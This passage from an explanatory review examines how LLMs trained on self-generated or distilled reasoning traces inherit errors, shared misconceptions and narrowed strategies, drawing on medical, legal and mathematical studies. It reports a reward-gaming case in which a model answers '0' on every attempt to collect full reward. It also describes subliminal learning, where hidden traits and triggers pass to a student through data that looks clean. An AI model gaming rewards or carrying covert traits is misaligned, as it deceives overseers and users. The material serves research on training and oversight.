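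The failure can also be cruder, as when Rahman and colleagues' model learned to give identical wrong answers. In a science example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model had to find the mass of sucrose needed for a solution. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its trace but gave "0" as its final answer, as it did for an unrelated physics problem. All its attempts gave the same answer, so it earned the full reward.

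Wrong labels do not always ruin training. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through the third round, when Gemini judged only 49% of its labels correct, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors can't fully explain the decline, and suspect that training a model on its own output also reduces diversity or amplifies its biases.

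Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, propose a reason why wrong labels can do so little harm. A model learns from a batch of many questions at once, and each question accounts for less than 1% of the change in its own answers. If the errors are unrelated, they push the model in different directions and mostly cancel out. The table above treats one question in isolation, so it overstates the danger when errors are unrelated.

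An experiment in mathematics compared the training update from corrupted labels with the one from true labels. A score of 1 means that both updates point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With about 20% of the labels wrong at random, the score was 1.01, which is 1 within measurement error. When the same percentage was wrong but the errors followed a rule based on response length, the score fell to 0.29. With 31% wrong under that rule, it was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction.

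Majority-vote errors behaved like the random errors, but true labels still gave better results. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a standard mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on true labels.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail where misconceptions are widely shared, and specialist fields probably have many of these. For example, the misconception that a normal test rules out a disease could affect questions about chest X-rays, blood tests and ECGs, and the resulting errors would all push the model in the same direction. The experiments cover only mathematics, so how often this happens in medicine or law is unknown.

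### Is checking easier than writing?

Supporters of self-training can reply that a model doesn't need to know the answer in advance if it can recognise a good one. For example, multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation is much easier than finding the factors. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap, and predicts that majority vote will remain a useful reward as long as the vote is more accurate than single answers.

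Some evidence from outside mathematics supports this. MedS3's PRM was trained on traces from the same 8-billion-parameter model that it later helped, and using it to choose among 32 answers raised the average score by 4.7 points. R-Zero improved on broader tests without any outside labels. But MedS3's PRM also relied on answer keys, and R-Zero practised on mathematics, where voting works relatively well, so neither shows that a model can check medical or legal reasoning unaided.

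The science model that answered "0" wrote traces that were better than the answers it rewarded, which is evidence against relying on the vote. A model's unaided judgement may not be reliable either, since Zeng and colleagues' judge faulted nearly every sound trace without the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps.

Whether checking a step is easier than writing it probably depends on the step. A model with access to the statutes can confirm that a cited section exists and contains the quoted words, even if it would have struggled to find the section itself. But a model that writes that a normal X-ray excludes dissection is unlikely to catch the error, because it would probably not have written the step if it knew this was false.

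## Do a teacher's errors pass to the student?

A model that trains on its own traces has little chance of correcting its own misconceptions. A stronger teacher knows more and makes fewer mistakes, but the student may take on the mistakes it does make. This could happen in three ways:

- The student copies a false claim. The teacher writes that a normal chest X-ray rules out aortic dissection, and the student learns to write the same.
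- The student learns the teacher's manner without the knowledge behind it. The teacher correctly writes that a clear CT angiogram, a detailed scan of the arteries, rules out dissection. The student learns to make confident exclusions, and makes one from a chest X-ray.
- A judge related to the teacher misses the error. The teacher writes the false claim about X-rays, and the model that checks the traces has learned the same falsehood and passes it.

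In medicine the best evidence is for imitation of the teacher's manner, and a more accurate teacher does not prevent it.

### Copying false claims

Some of a teacher's false claims almost certainly pass directly to the student, but there is little direct measurement of how many. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the parts of a distilled model's answer to their likely source. The method attributes a part to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the student did before distillation. Distilled models produced teacher-derived reasoning even on new questions, so what they learn carries over beyond the training examples. The study didn't look specifically at errors.

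Biases are a closer parallel. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models gave stereotyped responses to harmless prompts 10.50% of the time, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. It suggests that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. But the increase alone doesn't show that the stereotypes came from the teacher, because further training of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

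### An audit of medical distillation

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MedS3, checked the reasoning steps. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write traces for the MedQA training questions, kept those with the right answer, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. Then they compared the student's traces on the 1,273 test questions before and after training.

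The main judge was Kimi-K2.6, a large model from another developer. It was given the question, the answer key and one step at a time, and labelled each step correct, erroneous or uncertain. The error rates below exclude the uncertain steps, about 9% of the total. A clinical expert also labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

| | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
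|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Step error, Kimi | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Step error, clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

After training, the model was more accurate and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, so the training succeeded by the usual measures. But by Kimi's labels, the average number of faulty steps per trace rose from 2.4 to 3.2, while the number of sound steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2.

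Most of the accuracy gain came from changing the outcome of close votes. Training turned 159 wrong majority answers into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the right answer was already the original student's second most common answer. The average share of samples with the right answer rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. A small shift towards the right answer can therefore improve the majority vote a lot without the student gaining much medical knowledge.

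### Is the judge to blame?

A surprising result from a model judge deserves suspicion, and Jiang and colleagues tested several ways in which Kimi could have misled them.

The distilled student wrote smoother prose, which might have made its claims look bolder. Kimi already had instructions to ignore tone and confidence, but the researchers also had it rewrite the original student's steps as fluent prose and the distilled student's as a numbered outline. Among the rewrites that kept the content, the error rate was 26.1% for the original student and 47.7% for the distilled student. When the judge couldn't see the answer key, the rates were 28.8% and 46.2%. Cutting all the traces into chunks of sentences, so that the students' own formatting didn't matter, gave 60.1% and 77.5%.

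With two smaller judges, the measured error rate also rose after training, from 9.7% to 17.3% with one and from 18.2% to 26.0% with the other. This is weak support, because both gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If those steps all count as correct, the increases shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. Kimi's increase stays at about 18 points whether its uncertain steps count as correct or erroneous.

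The rise seems real, but its size is uncertain. Estimates of the share of the distilled student's steps that are false range from 17% to 78%, depending on the judge and on how the program divides the trace.

The clinician's check is the only one that doesn't rely on a model, but it is small. If each model supplied 50 steps, the 13-point difference between the student before and after training could easily be chance, but the 38-point difference between the distilled student and its teacher could not. The check is good evidence that a teacher that makes few errors can have a much less reliable student, and weaker evidence that the training made the student worse.

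The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on traces from Qwen3-14B, a weaker model than DeepSeek. The student's step error rose to 41.1%, about half the increase seen with DeepSeek. Yet Qwen3-14B's own traces had an error rate of 31.5% in a separate check, well above DeepSeek's 17.3%. So the student made more errors when it was trained on the more accurate teacher's traces. Two teachers are too few to establish a rule, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the student, so its traces may have been easier for the student to learn from.

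### Which steps got worse, and in which settings

The researchers used keywords to sort steps by their role. The error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8% for steps that propose or weigh possible diagnoses, and by 16 to 20 points for other kinds of reasoning step. Errors in the diagnosis steps are especially concerning because physicians need to catch missed or distorted alternatives. However, Kimi, the judge, was shown the correct answer, which may have led it to fault a step merely for raising another diagnosis, such as aortic dissection in a patient with a heart attack. With the answer hidden, the error rate for these steps rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the paired difference was no longer statistically significant. The overall rise in errors holds up, but the extra rise in differential diagnosis may come largely from showing the judge the answer.

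The researchers repeated the comparison with other students and tests:

| Student and test | Accuracy, one answer | Step error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% to 80.8% | 31.5% to 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% to 84.2% | 22.8% to 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% to 73.6% | 31.2% to 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6% to 59.4% | 32.2% to 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (clinical cases) | 53.4% to 57.4% | 65.5% to 78.4% |
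| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% to 67.6% | 56.5% to 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% to 94.6% | 9.2% to 8.6% |

In the first five rows, step error rose whether or not accuracy did. In the last two, it did not rise. The student could already answer nearly all of the grade-school science questions in ARC-Challenge, and the reasoning is short and closely tied to the answer, which left little room for plausible but unsound steps.

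Mistral-7B was so weak before training that the teacher's traces seem to have taught it some medicine. However, Kimi gave no verdict on 14.9% of Mistral-7B's steps after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57%, no better than before training.

Grade-school mathematics gave a different pattern. Step error was 6.7% for the original student, 8.8% for the teacher and 11.3% for the distilled student. Since the teacher's traces contained more errors than the student's own, plain copying could explain part of that rise. It can't explain much of the medical result. Even if the student had picked up errors at the teacher's rate, they would make up about a third of its total by Kimi's labels and a seventeenth by the clinician's. (The audit didn't check which of the student's false claims also appear in the training traces. A false claim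 that the teacher made once could turn up many times in the student.)

### Learning the manner without the knowledge

Jiang and colleagues argue that training on cleaner traces makes the steps worse because the student learns to choose answers and write like an expert without gaining the knowledge to support each claim. A teacher that writes "the absence of fever makes infection unlikely" may have good grounds for it in that patient. The student learns to write sentences of this form but has to guess the details. Many of the faulty steps were of this kind, pointing to the right disease but overstating an association or including a false exclusion.

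The student's use of cautious words fits this account. Words such as "may" and "likely" were about as frequent after training as before, although the error rate had risen by 20 points, so a reader who judged a whole trace by how cautious it sounded would not have noticed the rise in errors. Within a trace, a hedged step was still about 24 points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

The researchers also tested the rival idea that the distilled student picks its answer first and then writes reasoning to justify it. Before writing any reasoning, the original student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75. The distilled student's average was 0.64, and it settled on its answer later. This counts against the simple version of the idea, though the researchers acknowledge they haven't found the full cause.

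*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) independently supports this by examining questions that students got right before distillation and wrong after it. On questions that depend on recall, students had picked up the teacher's overconfidence and stated false facts. On reasoning questions, they reached a correct intermediate answer, then copied the teacher's habit of rechecking ("Wait, let me verify") and abandoned the answer. When the teacher continued from the same point, it stayed correct 89% to 95% of the time. Rechecking helps a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones, but the students had learned to recheck without learning to make that distinction.

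*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites findings that larger teachers do not always produce better students, and that a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine the student's quality. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes to test whether a particular student can use a particular trace. A program shows the student the start of a correct trace and counts how often the student finishes it successfully. This could help a developer choose traces that a small model can follow. But in medicine the test would have the same weakness as rollout labels, since a student can finish correctly from a false step.

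### Why filtering by answer removes so little

Most developers rely on answer filtering to keep errors out of the training data. Filtering works less well the more often flawed traces reach the right answer.

Suppose that 40% of a teacher's traces contain a flawed step. Sound traces reach the right answer 95% of the time and flawed ones 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 traces, 600 are sound, and 570 of those pass the filter. The other 400 are flawed, and 240 of those pass. Bayes' rule gives the share of the kept traces that are flawed:

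P(flawed | right answer) = 240 / (240 + 570) ≈ 0.30

The filter has thrown away 19% of the data and lowered the flawed share from 40% to 30%.

In algebra, a flawed trace might reach the right answer only 5% of the time. The same filter would then keep 20 flawed traces and 570 sound ones, a flawed share of about 3%. At the other extreme, if the teacher has seen the answer, the share stays at about 40%. The filter's effect depends on the ratio between the rates at which flawed and sound traces reach the right answer, and multiple-choice questions in medicine bring that ratio closer to 1.

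In the audit, the distilled student's trace ended in the right answer on 943 of the 1,273 questions. Keeping only those traces would have lowered its step error from 50.3% to 40.5%. This reduction matters if a developer trains another model on the traces, as often happens.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training. The student's step error on these questions rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. An answer filter would have passed all of these traces, so it would not have revealed the increase.

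### Can incorrect traces teach good reasoning?

There is also evidence that errors in the training traces hardly matter. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write 48,000 traces for 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained separate students on the 22,222 traces with right answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones. Across four students and two training objectives, students trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones. A 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 43.2% after training on wrong-answer traces and to 42.8% after training on right-answer traces. Training on science questions gave similar results.

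The students didn't simply memorise the wrong answers either. When Yu and colleagues tested that same student on its training problems, the version trained on wrong answers had improved by 21.5 points and the other version by 23.3. They conclude that distillation mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and following a derivation to the end. Training on problems the student could already solve brought similar gains, which supports this view.

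Medical developers should probably still worry about errors, because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues called a trace incorrect if its final answer was wrong, and never audited the steps. One of their examples starts a long product from the wrong term but makes no other mistake. They acknowledge that many of the incorrect traces were nearly correct, so the results provide little evidence about traces whose reasoning is mostly bad. They also scored the students on final answers, and in the medical audit final answers improved while the steps got worse.

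The two studies agree on the main point that student models learned the form of good reasoning and gave better answers. In mathematics, that form helps a lot because the model can derive most of what it needs. But a student model in medicine needs to have learned facts such as how often a chest X-ray misses a dissection, because it can't derive them from first principles.

Errors in mathematics may also be less likely to pass to the student than errors in medicine. Unrelated mistakes may largely cancel out in training, as Wilson and colleagues argue for wrong majority votes, but a teacher's misconception about X-rays would recur in every relevant case. Neither distillation study tests this directly. An experiment could insert the same false claim into many sound medical traces and check how often the student repeats it for new patients.

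Keeping incorrect traces makes sense for a mathematics model short of data. When Yu and colleagues had only 512 correct traces, adding five incorrect ones for each raised accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. But if people will read a medical model's traces or use them for oversight, good answers do not show that a model trained on flawed data produces sound traces.

### When the judge shares the teacher's mistake

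Adding a model judge to the filter helps only if the judge's errors differ from the teacher's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

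Suppose a teacher gets 100 questions wrong, and the judge would also get 50 of them wrong. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 50, the judge will approve 30 of the teacher's errors. If they matched only by chance, it would approve about 17.

Choosing a judge from another developer only partly reduces the errors it shares with the teacher. On the second leaderboard, two models agreed on wrong answers about 7 points more often if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more often if they shared an architecture. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they shared neither. So the most accurate models, which a developer would most want as teacher and judge, are also among the most likely to share mistakes.

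Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models. A judge less accurate than the teacher could therefore reject correct steps as well as accept wrong ones.

Law shows a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A panel of judges might therefore be no better than its best member.

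Both studies concern answers to multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often a judge misses a false step. In the medical audit, Kimi faulted 17.3% of the teacher's steps and the clinician only 2.4%, so there is no sign that Kimi was overlooking the teacher's errors on a large scale. But an audit by a model is least able to detect errors that the student simply copied from the teacher. If the teacher, the student and Kimi had all learned the false rule that a normal X-ray excludes dissection, Kimi would have counted that step as correct in every trace where it appeared.

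### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a trait passes to the student through data that contain no visible sign of it, so even a perfect judge would find nothing to reject. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers prompt a teacher to love owls and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A program discards replies that contain anything but numbers. The researchers then train a student on the remaining lists, without the prompt about owls. The student names owls far more often than it did before training when asked for its favourite animal.

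The main condition for transfer is that teacher and student start from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original work, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A shared base model probably matters because the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, and a student with nearly the same weights matches those numbers most easily by moving towards the preference too.

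Later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. They did not find it at all in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports clear transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its trait.

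Feng and colleagues dispute that LoRA is necessary. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, while the fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Too little data may therefore explain the earlier failures. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found stronger transfer with more data, in models that read images.

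A teacher can pass on more than preferences this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1% in one set-up and to 59.8% in another, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A medical error that appeared only for certain patients would be similarly hard to notice.

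These experiments did not test a false medical belief, which is a different kind of trait. The closest evidence weighs against hidden transfer. In *Subliminal Steering*, a statement that relates two things, such as "AI is superior to humans", did not pass from a prompted teacher to its student, and "a normal X-ray excludes dissection" has the same form. In any case, a teacher with that belief would state it openly in its traces, and a student could learn it directly from them.

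The need for a shared base model also limits the risk. The known conditions mostly exclude a student and teacher from different developers, such as Qwen learning from DeepSeek. In a related effect called phantom transfer, however, preferences did pass between different base models through ordinary text. Feng and colleagues cite later work that attributes this to faint traces of the preference in the wording. Teacher and student would share a base if a hospital fine-tuned an open model on its own records, used it to write training traces, and trained a fresh copy of the same open model on them. A specialist could then approve every trace without learning what else the student had picked up.

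## Does distilled reasoning narrow the strategies a model uses?

Error-free traces can still harm a student model if they all use the same approach. A student that has learned only one approach fails on problems that need another, however many attempts it gets. In mathematics, fine-tuning on worked solutions often has this effect. The student gets more questions right on the first attempt, but solves fewer than before fine-tuning when it can try many times. The extent of this effect in medicine and law is much less clear.

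### Strategy and wording

A reasoning strategy is the route from the question to the answer, whatever words describe it. Two physicians could reach the diagnosis in the chest-pain case by different routes:

- **Recognising a pattern.** Crushing pain with ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF is the typical picture of an inferior myocardial infarction, so that is the diagnosis.
- **Eliminating alternatives.** The pain could come from a heart attack, a clot in the lung or an aortic dissection. A CT angiogram shows no clot and no tear, which leaves the heart attack.

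The first route misses a dissection that produces the same ECG, while the second misses any disease the physician left off the list, so the two fail on different patients. A model that writes "classic presentation" instead of "typical picture" is still using the same route.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 traces for each grade-school mathematics problem. They measured variety by counting the distinct final answers, counting the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and comparing the traces' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Counting operation sequences comes closest to counting strategies, but it works only when a program can read each step as an operation such as 5 + 3 = 8. For a clinical trace, a specialist or a model has to label the strategy.

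Coverage is a less direct measure. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and researchers report it as pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Coverage is the average over all problems.

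Pass@k is a poor measure for multiple-choice exams because lucky guesses inflate it, just as they inflate rollout labels. With five options, random guessing gives a pass@8 of 83%.

### Which metrics notice a lost strategy?

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested this with 90 pairs of independently written correct solutions, nearly all to Olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers gradually replaced the steps of the second solution in each pair with paraphrases of the matching steps in the first, until both followed the same steps in different words. A good metric should fall sharply as more steps are replaced.

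| Metric | What it measures | Change after full replacement | Pairs that changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | Share of words that are different | +0.5% | 52 of 90 |
| Inverted Self-BLEU | Lack of shared phrases | −17.9% | 66 of 90 |
| Vendi Score | Spread of the embeddings | −4.2% | 88 of 90 |
| PLDiv, clusters | Gaps between groups of steps | −9.0% | 85 of 90 |
| PLDiv, loops | Separate routes between the same endpoints | −59.5% | 86 of 90 |

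Counting different words missed the change completely. The loop version of PLDiv did best because two routes that share a question and an answer form a loop when a program maps their steps by similarity. As the routes merge, the loop closes. The program connects steps that lie within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. Each loop appears at some distance b and fills in at a larger distance d, and the score is:

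PLDiv = ¼ Σ (d − b)²

The squaring makes the fall look steeper, since a 36% shorter loop lifetime lowers the score by 59%. But the loop score was the best predictor of how much of the second route had been lost, explaining 56% of the variation, compared with 32% for the Vendi Score and 11% for inverted Self-BLEU.

The test simulated collapse using paraphrases written by GPT-5.6, so it doesn't show how often training causes collapse. PLDiv also ignores exact duplicates. A set with 99 copies of one trace and one copy of an alternative scores the same as a set with one copy of each, although a student trained on the first set would rarely see the alternative.

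This result suggests that developers who paraphrase their data to vary it may change the wording without changing the reasoning strategies. For example, a medical dataset could pass a check for varied vocabulary even if every trace in it uses the process of elimination.

### How accuracy can rise as coverage falls

Suppose strategy A solves 60% of problems and strategy B solves only the other 40%. A model picks one of the two at random for each attempt. As training makes it favour A, its scores change like this:

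| Attempts that use A | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 58% | 82.8% |
| 99% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

A developer who tracks only pass@1 sees steady improvement, while the model becomes unable to solve 40% of the problems.

Dang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the average error rate and how much the error rate varies from problem to problem. For two attempts the relation is exact:

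average pass@2 = 1 − (average error rate)² − variance of the error rate

The evenly mixed model has an error rate of 0.5 on every problem, so the variance across problems is zero and pass@2 is 75%. The model that always uses A has a lower average error rate, 0.4, but it always solves some problems and never solves others, so the variance is 0.24 and pass@2 is 60%. For more than two attempts, the researchers prove only an upper limit on pass@k, which also falls as the average error rate or the variance grows.

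Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. The PRMs that Gadetsky and colleagues tested sometimes missed a correct solution among the eight they were given. A hospital that uses a model's first answer gains nothing from a high pass@8. The ideal model in the example would use B on the problems that need it and solve every problem at the first attempt.

### Choices without reasons

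In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue that training pushes a model towards one strategy because the training traces contain "forks in the road", places where several next steps are possible and nothing explains the one taken.

Their simplest test is a puzzle made of linked definitions. In one example, n is 10 and the question asks for x. One chain of definitions runs from n through m and k to h. The other gives l as n + 19, j as l + 17 and x as j + 2, so only this chain leads to the answer. The researchers wrote the training solutions in two ways:

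- The forward version starts at n and computes l, then j, then x. At the first step, m would have been an equally valid thing to compute, and the solution doesn't say why it chose l.
- The reverse version starts at x and substitutes backwards. It never has to choose, because each variable has only one definition.

They trained two small models on 6,400 of these puzzles, with chains of length ten. With reverse solutions, the models soon reached near-perfect scores for any number of attempts, and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The models had become very confident at the fork, and equally so whether they chose the right branch or the wrong one. Just reordering the definitions could change their choice.

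Working backwards might be easier, so the researchers added a third version. It kept the forward order but began with a sentence naming the variables that the target depends on, which shows which branch to take. Coverage no longer collapsed. The larger model's pass@1 rose from 32% to 80% during training, and its pass@32 rose from 94% to 100%. This is good evidence that the missing reason for choosing a branch caused the collapse, although the added sentence also solves much of the problem by tracing the whole chain back from the target.

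Clinical traces probably contain many forks of this kind. After the ECG, a physician might treat the heart attack at once or order a CT scan first, depending on details such as whether the pulses match in both arms. A teacher's trace that goes straight to treatment without mentioning the pulses doesn't show the student what that choice depends on. Asking teachers to explain their choice would be an easy remedy to try, though the reason they give can be made up.

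### Two strategies for each problem

Nguyen and colleagues then moved to grade-school mathematics, which a model can solve in words or with a short Python program. They built two training sets, each with half its solutions in words and half in code. In one set, each problem had only one kind of solution, while in the other, every problem had both.

When the training data contained only one kind of solution per problem, pass@1 improved throughout training, but coverage over many attempts peaked and then dropped sharply. Coverage fell only slightly when the data contained both kinds for each problem. The overall mix of the two kinds was the same in both cases, so a varied dataset can still teach a student model to use one strategy on each question.

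The training loss explains why. Let q be the probability that the student answers a particular question with code. If the question appears only with a code solution, the relevant part of the loss is −log q, which is lowest when q is 1. If it appears once with a code solution and once with a solution in words, the loss is −log q − log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.5. In the first case, training pushes the student toward certainty and toward relying on any feature of the question that predicts the right kind of solution. No feature was useful here, because the kind depended only on which solutions the researchers had sampled. By the end of training, the student answered most test questions almost always in code or almost always in words.

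By this standard, some medical pipelines look poorly designed to preserve a variety of strategies. Mu and colleagues kept one trace per question. Sun and colleagues kept two, but prompted all their teachers to follow the same six steps, one of which was to eliminate options, so the two traces probably reason in similar ways. A developer could request one trace that recognises the pattern and another that eliminates alternatives for the same patient. With a fixed number of traces, this would halve the number of patients covered, and someone would still have to check both traces.

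The choice between strategies can also depend on trivial cues. Some models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 either work straight through a problem or stop to check their work, and the first word of the trace largely determines which. One of these models added 66 and 50 in base 7 and got 116. When the researchers made it begin with "Okay", it checked its work and reached the correct answer, 146. But the same opening led a smaller model to reject Athens as the capital of Greece and answer Thessaloniki.

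This suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. The researchers sampled the first word of each attempt from the eight most likely candidates and recovered much of the lost coverage, so the unused strategies must still have been in the model. However, making all the model's word choices more random worked nearly as well by the end of training, with a pass@8 of 72% for one model, compared with 73% for the targeted method.

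### Averaging early and late versions

Dang and colleagues found a similar loss of coverage without building any forks into the data. They fine-tuned two small models for ten passes over about 30,000 mathematics examples. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and declined. In the model whose traces they examined, all three measures of variety fell, and most of its attempts at a problem converged on a single trace.

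Their remedy is to average the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of an early and a late version of the model:

averaged weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights

The early version comes from the end of the first pass, when the model's attempts still vary. The averaged model had higher coverage and pass@1 than the late version. It also did 5–7% better when a vote or a reward model chose among many answers to harder problems. Making a late version's word choices more random also increased coverage, but lowered its accuracy on single attempts. Averaging takes almost no extra work if the developer has saved an early version.

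The loss of coverage was milder in the experiment that most resembles current distillation. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 114,000 mathematics, science and coding questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on competition mathematics. The variety of its attempts still fell, but pass@16 and pass@32 continued to rise, though more slowly than before. Less variety doesn't always reduce coverage, because a student can learn enough from a strong teacher to make up for the strategies it stops using.

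Reinforcement learning after distillation is unlikely to restore the strategies a model has lost. Dang and colleagues analysed a simplified model that chooses among several equally good options and a bad one. They prove that under two common algorithms the model eventually settles on only one of the good options, unless training penalises it for moving away from its starting point. With that penalty, one of the algorithms preserves the starting mix of good options but never widens it.

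### Which traces, and which parts, to keep

Long traces often contain several attempts at the same problem, including failed ones. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, used a model to split such traces into separate approaches and group similar ones. They then removed repeated approaches, keeping at least one from each group. In a further version, they also removed approaches that led to a wrong answer. These are the students' scores on 500 hard school mathematics problems:

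| Student and teacher | Original traces | Repeats removed | Repeats and wrong approaches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, taught by R1 | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, taught by QwQ | 85.3% | 87.7% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, taught by QwQ | 65.3% | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, taught by R1 | 61.7% | 62.8% | 65.5% |

Removing repeats from the reasoning traces mostly helped. Removing the wrong approaches as well lowered the scores of every student model except the smallest, and the students then tried fewer distinct approaches to each problem. Luo and colleagues conclude that variety makes long traces useful. They also suggest that scores may have dropped because the deletions removed examples of self-correction, where the trace made a mistake and later fixed it.

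In medicine, a "wrong approach" will often be a diagnosis that the physician was right to consider. A trace might include a suspicion of dissection and a CT scan to check for it before returning to the diagnosis of a heart attack. A filter that deletes every line of thought leading away from the known answer would delete both. The false claim about the chest X-ray should be deleted, because it is wrong whichever line of reasoning the trace follows. A filter for specialist traces needs to distinguish such errors from reasonable alternatives, which requires a person or system able to judge the step.

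Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, tested whether it helps to select traces by strategy in the first place. DeepSeek-R1 answered questions from fields including medicine and law, and a Llama model listed the strategies in each trace, such as checking a result or backtracking. The researchers favoured traces with a moderately large number of strategies, and compared this with other ways of choosing 10,000 examples. Averaged over four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, a Llama student scored:

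- 47.3% with traces chosen for their strategies
- 46.4% with random traces
- 45.7% with questions spread evenly by meaning
- 42.4% with questions spread evenly across topics

Varied reasoning therefore helped a little, but deliberately varying the questions did not. With 500,000 examples, the benefit was about 1.4 points for the Llama student and close to zero for a Qwen student. These scores are for single attempts, so they don't measure coverage. Even a trace that includes checking and backtracking may follow only one route to the answer.

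Developers can also protect valid approaches while correcting a student model's mistakes. In full self-distillation, the model attempts a question, and a copy that has seen a correct solution then guides every word of the attempt. *Beyond Imitation* reports that on science questions, this guidance pushed harder on the sound steps before the first error than on the error itself. If the student began by eliminating alternatives but the correct solution relied on recognising a pattern, training would discourage the elimination even if the student's only mistake came later.

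The paper's alternative, ROSD, has the model compare its failed attempt with a successful one, write down what went wrong, and quote the first faulty sentence. Training then skips everything before that sentence. According to the paper, ROSD scored higher than full self-distillation and preserved more variety. But it looks for errors only in attempts with wrong answers, so it would count the chest-pain trace as a success.

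### When a single strategy is enough

Convergence is harmless, and often desirable, when one strategy works for nearly every case. For the kidney-dose calculation, a hospital wants the same formula applied in the same order each time so that a pharmacist can check the result quickly. Much of accounting is similar. If strategy A in the earlier example solved 99% of problems, always using it would lower coverage by one percentage point and make the model far more predictable.

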